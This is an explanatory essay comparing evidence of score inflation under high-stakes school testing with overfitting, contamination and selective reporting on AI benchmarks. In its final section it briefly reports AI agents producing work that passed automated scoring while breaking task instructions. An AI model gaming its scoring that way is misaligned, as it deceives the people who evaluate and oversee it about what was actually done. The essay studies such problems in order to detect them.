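A retest in another district comes closer to a direct check on Goodhart's law than the Chicago study does. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied an unnamed large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial exam, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. When the test changed, third-grade maths scores in the typical school dropped from a grade equivalent of 4.25 to 3.7. (A grade equivalent gives a score as a school year and month, so 3.7 is typical of a child seven months into third grade.) By 1990 scores had climbed back to 4.3.

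If that recovery had reflected better maths skills, pupils should also have done well on the old exam, Test C. The researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools in 1990, and the typical school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. After they adjusted for Test C's outdated national norms, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months.

Unlike Jacob, Koretz and his co-authors could also check whether pupils did poorly on Test C because it had no consequences and they did not try. They gave about 136 pupils a different version of Test B, also with nothing at stake. In maths these pupils came out at the 78th percentile on both versions. Neither low effort nor memorising particular questions is therefore likely to explain the poor results on Test C. What the pupils had learned seems to have carried over to new questions of the same kind but not fully to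 another publisher's exam.

Schools had probably been preparing pupils for Test C while it was the official exam. The four-month fall between 1986 and 1990 therefore suggests that some of the earlier score had depended on that preparation, and it does not mean that children knew less maths in 1990. The results were preliminary, covered one grade in one district, and were less consistent in reading. Reading scores on Test C had fallen by about the same amount since 1986, but the typical school did about equally well on the two exams in 1990.

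Comparisons with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) cover far more schools. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, McCaffrey, Stecher and their co-authors at RAND used this low-stakes survey to check the state's rapidly rising scores. They reported that Texas fourth-graders had improved more in maths on the NAEP than pupils nationally, but less than they had on the state test. Texas eighth-graders had not improved more than pupils nationally. In Chicago, eighth-graders' gains carried over best, so pupils' age does not seem to determine whether gains carry over.

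In 2007, Jacob made similar comparisons in four states and found considerable score inflation, even where the testing systems were quite different. According to reardon, Ho and Min's *Two Watches* (2026), state test scores across those four states grew by about 0.08 SD more than NAEP scores over two years. *Two Watches* extended the comparison to 2009–2024, using 628 pairs of two-year trends in maths and reading. Leaving out the pandemic years, it put the average excess at about 0.05 SD, with a range from 0.01 SD in 2011–13 to 0.09 SD in 2013–15.

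Goodhart's law predicts such a gap, but the gap does not measure inflation alone. As reardon and his co-authors noted, a state's test may match what its schools teach more closely than the NAEP does. Scores on the two kinds of test also tended to rise and fall together. The researchers estimated the correlation between the trends at 0.74 to 0.83 after allowing for measurement error. A state test can therefore exaggerate progress and still show fairly well where progress has been faster.

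Other studies found that accountability raised results that schools had no direct reason to manipulate. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) examined the federal law of 2002 that required every state to test pupils annually and judge schools by the results. Dee and Jacob compared NAEP trends in states where this was new with trends in states that already had similar systems. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.22 SD. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade maths, mainly among low achievers, but none in reading. NAEP scores had few consequences for these pupils or their teachers, so the maths gains are hard to attribute to preparation for a particular exam.

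Earnings are even further removed from what a teacher can drill. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed five cohorts of Texas pupils who entered ninth grade between 1995 and 1999. To avoid a "Low-Performing" rating, a high school needed a minimum share of pupils to pass the state exam. The minimum rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 50 percent in 2000, so a school could be at risk of the rating with one cohort but not with another. Pupils in the at-risk cohorts scored higher in maths, took more maths courses, and were more likely to finish a four-year degree. At 25 they earned about 1 percent more. Nearly all of the benefit went to pupils who had entered high school with low scores.

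At schools close to earning the higher "Recognized" rating, by contrast, test scores did not improve, and low-scoring pupils went on to complete less education and earn less. Deming and his co-authors found strong, though not conclusive, signs that these schools had been classifying weak pupils as special education cases to keep them out of the results. In Chicago, special education placements rose most in the weakest schools, but Jacob had no data on what later happened to those children.

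The Texas results fit the multitask model well. Deming and his co-authors explained that an incentive is worth having if what people do to raise the measure also serves the real goal. Teaching more maths to pupils who were about to fail served that goal, but reclassifying them apparently did not. Every school in the study was under the same statewide system, however, so comparing them cannot show whether the system made Texas pupils as a whole better off.

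## What can the study tell us about overfitting to AI benchmarks?

AI developers also compete on tests, called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Benchmark scores now influence purchasing and investment decisions, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A model overfits to a benchmark when it improves more on the benchmark than on new tasks of the same kind.

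Several AI researchers have compared this with schooling. Song and his co-authors distinguish exam technique from the ability to handle unseen tasks. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, compares it with IQ tests, where coaching raises a person's score but makes the test worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law and names education as another field with the same problem.

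AI researchers seem not to cite Jacob's 2005 study, although economists of education do, for example in *Assessments in Education* (2022). *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) uses newspaper reports for its examples of teachers altering scores. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) does cite research from Chicago as evidence of teaching to the test, but it cites Jacob and Levitt's paper on cheating. The 2005 article would have been a better source, since drilling fractions distorts a score in quite a different way from altering answer sheets.

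A study of schoolchildren is no evidence about what AI labs do, but Jacob's checks on Chicago's scores have rough counterparts in AI:

| Chicago | AI |
|---|---|
| The ITBS | A public benchmark on which developers want to do well |
| The IGAP | A new or private test of the same ability |
| Gains question by question | Gains by type of task |
| Pupils missing from the official results | Versions of a model whose scores the developer doesn't publish |
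| Pupils' effort on the day | The wording of the prompt and the computing budget for each question |

The last pair matches least closely. The conditions of a test can change a model's score, even though a model doesn't lose motivation near the end as a student might. Fodor cites a study in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

### How scoring could steer a lab

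In the multitask model, rewarding some duties draws effort away from others. Haupt and his co-authors adapted this model to a benchmark designer and an AI lab.

The designer first decides how much each question counts towards the total score. The lab then divides its effort between activities such as pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text), fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. It puts more effort into activities that raise scores on heavily weighted questions and less into expensive activities. It also dislikes risk, since a costly training run may turn out badly by chance. The designer anticipates how the lab will respond and chooses the weights that maximize the value to society minus the lab's costs and the burden of risk.

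With one question and one activity, the designer maximises

wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

where

- v is the weight on the question
- w is the value to society of one unit of improvement
- x is how easily the lab can improve performance
- s is the variance of the score, meaning how much it moves by chance
- r is how strongly the lab dislikes risk.

The first term is the social value of the improvement, the second is what the lab spends on it, and the third is the cost of the risk. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

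v = xw / (x + rs)

Suppose w = 10, x = 4, r = 2 and s = 3. The best weight is 40 / (4 + 6) = 4, below the social value of 10 because the score is noisy. If a better test cut s to 0.5, the best weight would rise to 40 / 5 = 8. If the noise stayed at 3 but the skill were harder to improve, with x = 1, the best weight would fall to 10 / 7, or about 1.4. A question with no social value would get no weight, however easy it was to improve scores on it.

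In the version with many questions, one activity can also improve performance on several questions at once, as better reading may have helped Chicago's pupils in science.

Most benchmarks average the scores on all their questions, which gives labs a reason to focus on the questions where improvement costs least. Haupt and colleagues estimated the cost of improvement for a standard collection of questions, using models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to raise scores on 50 percent of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35 percent and pretraining on 14 percent. The median cost of improvement was 29 times as high for the questions where pretraining was cheapest as for those where fine-tuning was cheapest. Chicago's teachers may have faced a similar choice between having children practise rounding and teaching them how to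 approach an unfamiliar word problem.

These estimates show where labs might be tempted to focus, but the researchers did not observe what any lab did. The leading models are also far larger than the ones they studied. Jacob had better evidence of behaviour because he could compare scores from before and after the stakes changed.

### Do the gains carry over to new questions?

One way to check for overfitting is to write a private counterpart to a public benchmark. An early example was GSM1k, which was modeled on a popular set of arithmetic problems. *NitiBench+* (2026) recounts that several families of models did up to 13 percent worse on GSM1k than on the public set.

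Comparing a model's scores on public and new questions is fair only if both sets were equally hard to begin with. Fodor reported that GPT-4, a 2023 model, got 65 percent of a benchmark's public physics questions right but only 26 percent of newly generated ones. He attributed the 39-point drop to contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, but some of it may have occurred because the new questions were harder.

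On *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored on average 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Publishing a question is unlikely to make models worse at it, so the public questions were probably harder. A difference in difficulty could also produce a gap of the same size in the other direction, so such a gap would be weak evidence of overfitting.

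*NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai law, addresses this by comparing its two parts at the outset. Thirteen models scored about the same on the part to be released as on the part to be kept private, and ranked in almost the same order on both. If a gap between the scores appears later, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain it.

Dates can also help, as they did in Chicago. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked at scores on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They divided the models at 6 February 2025, because those released earlier could not have trained on the questions. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on an older maths benchmark and checked whether later models beat the prediction. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference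 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Modest contamination is still possible, and the method could not detect training that raised both scores, such as heavy practice on competition maths in general.

Zhang and his co-authors also compared progress by subject, much as Jacob compared types of question. They estimated that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3 to 94 percent on hard maths problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Developers may have found it easier to train models on maths problems, since a computer can check the answers. But small models may also be unable to store all the facts that MMLU-Pro requires, so uneven progress is not enough to show overfitting.

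### Narrow teaching without leaked questions

The closest parallel with Chicago is an experiment by researchers at Apple, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, trained a model on the top tenth of the text, and tested it on those ten benchmarks and 39 others. For comparison, they trained models of the same size on the same amount of text chosen in other ways. The average scores were:

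| Choice of training text | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Existing general-purpose filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Choosing training text to suit the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points compared with the general-purpose filter, but lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points. Leaked questions can't explain the gain, because removing text that overlapped with the test questions made a difference of only 0.2 points in a smaller run. The amount of training text was fixed, so adding more of one kind left less room for another, as when a school takes time from social studies to teach reading.

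The trade-off was much sharper when the researchers chose text for a single benchmark. Text chosen for LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, produced a score of 75.5 on that test but only 26.2 on MMLU, an exam in academic subjects where guessing would get about 25. Text chosen for MMLU produced scores of 53.0 on MMLU and 59.2 on LAMBADA.

This is more direct evidence of narrow teaching than Jacob had, since the researchers controlled what each model learned from. The comparison with the general-purpose filter is harder to interpret, because its developers had chosen it by repeated testing on benchmarks, and the 39 tests came from the same project's collection. Part of the filter's 2.1-point lead may therefore reflect overfitting too.

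### Familiarity, effort and selective reporting

Familiarity with a kind of task can raise a score, as effort on the day can. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to remove its influence from AI scores. They started with a small maths model and several fine-tuned versions of it, whose published scores were on average 27 points higher than the original's. They then gave every model the same extra training. They first trained each model on one question with its answer, to teach the format, and then on the benchmark's own questions without answers, rewarding it for matching the answer it gave most often.

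After this the gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel concluded that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That may be right, but the extra training could also have taught the original model some of what the others had already learned. If pupils from an unprepared school caught up after a month of practice, this would show that the practice worked quickly, not that it was worthless. Models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept some of their lead, so familiarity does not explain all the gains.

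Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a score too low. On a test of diagnosing patients from hospital records, the same extra training brought a model's accuracy close to that of doctors. Chicago pupils who left questions blank before 1996 may also have known more than their scores reflected.

Gains from remembering leaked questions are hard to separate from gains from extra computation. Song and colleagues gave models 100 test questions, first through a faithful copy and then through one or more deliberately damaged rewrites. Several models did better with the damaged versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the rewrites had helped the models recall leaked questions. However, producing several rewrites also gives a model more computation and more chances to work on the problem, which may have helped as extra effort helps a pupil.

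Selective reporting in Chicago has a clearer counterpart in AI benchmarks. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, which found that companies had tested dozens of private versions of their models and published the best. Jacob could add Chicago's excluded pupils back into the data, but outsiders usually can't add back the results of unpublished models.

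Choosing the best-scoring of many versions also favours lucky ones. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examined one entry in a contest to measure muscles in ultrasound images, and found that its large design choices held up on private data but its small ones did not. A gain of 0.003 in the public score had only about a 60 to 70 percent chance of reflecting a real improvement.

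### Inflated scores and stable rankings

If Chicago's pupils had all been drilled equally, their ranking would have stayed the same. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found something similar in AI. They compared models' answers to published questions with their answers to paraphrases of those questions. A model that knows the subject should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the published wording should do better on the originals.

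They first tried the method on 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions. Training on the test questions produced a gap of about 19 percentage points, while training only on the benchmark's legitimate practice material produced none. These figures are adjusted for the difficulty of the paraphrases. On one benchmark, rewording made the questions so much harder that even models that had not trained on the test questions scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

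Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 publicly released models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with the paraphrases. The two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no model moved by more than three places. By contrast, one deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on an arithmetic benchmark. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of public model and benchmark showed consistent signs that the model had benefited more than its peers.

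The evidence for stable rankings among these models is strong, but the evidence for inflated scores comes from the deliberately contaminated models and from earlier research, because the method cannot detect inflation that all the public models share. The public models are also from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which newer systems have overtaken. A developer could also evade the check by training on paraphrases.

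*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks have been useful despite Goodhart's law. Stable rankings would help to explain how. They would be more reassuring to a company choosing between two models, which mainly needs to know which is better, than to a hospital, which needs to know whether the better one is good enough.

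### Where the comparison breaks down

A child who learns fractions to pass the ITBS can use them elsewhere, but a leaked answer that a model has memorised is almost useless outside the benchmark. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), a theoretical paper on machine learning, quotes Daniel Koretz's list of seven kinds of test preparation, which range from working harder and teaching more, through shifting time between topics, to coaching and cheating. People use "benchmark overfitting" to describe nearly as wide a range of practices. Choosing training text to suit a benchmark resembles shifting time between topics, while training on leaked questions is closer to what the contractors did in Texarkana.

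A model can also become more capable while its developers overfit a benchmark. If its score rises from 60 to 80 on a public test and from 60 to 70 on an equally difficult private one, half of the public gain is real by this measure. In the Apple experiment, text chosen to suit the 39 other benchmarks raised the average on the ten standard ones from 63.3 with unfiltered text to 65.0.

Cheating by AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, is a different problem. Fodor describes a benchmark of seven machine-learning assignments in which models several times produced work that scored well automatically but that human checkers rejected for breaking the instructions. This is more like altering answer sheets than drilling fractions. A private second test might not reveal it, because an agent that exploits the automatic scoring on one task may do the same on the next.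 People who test AI agents therefore need to inspect how an agent got its score, much as Jacob and Levitt examined pupils' answers.
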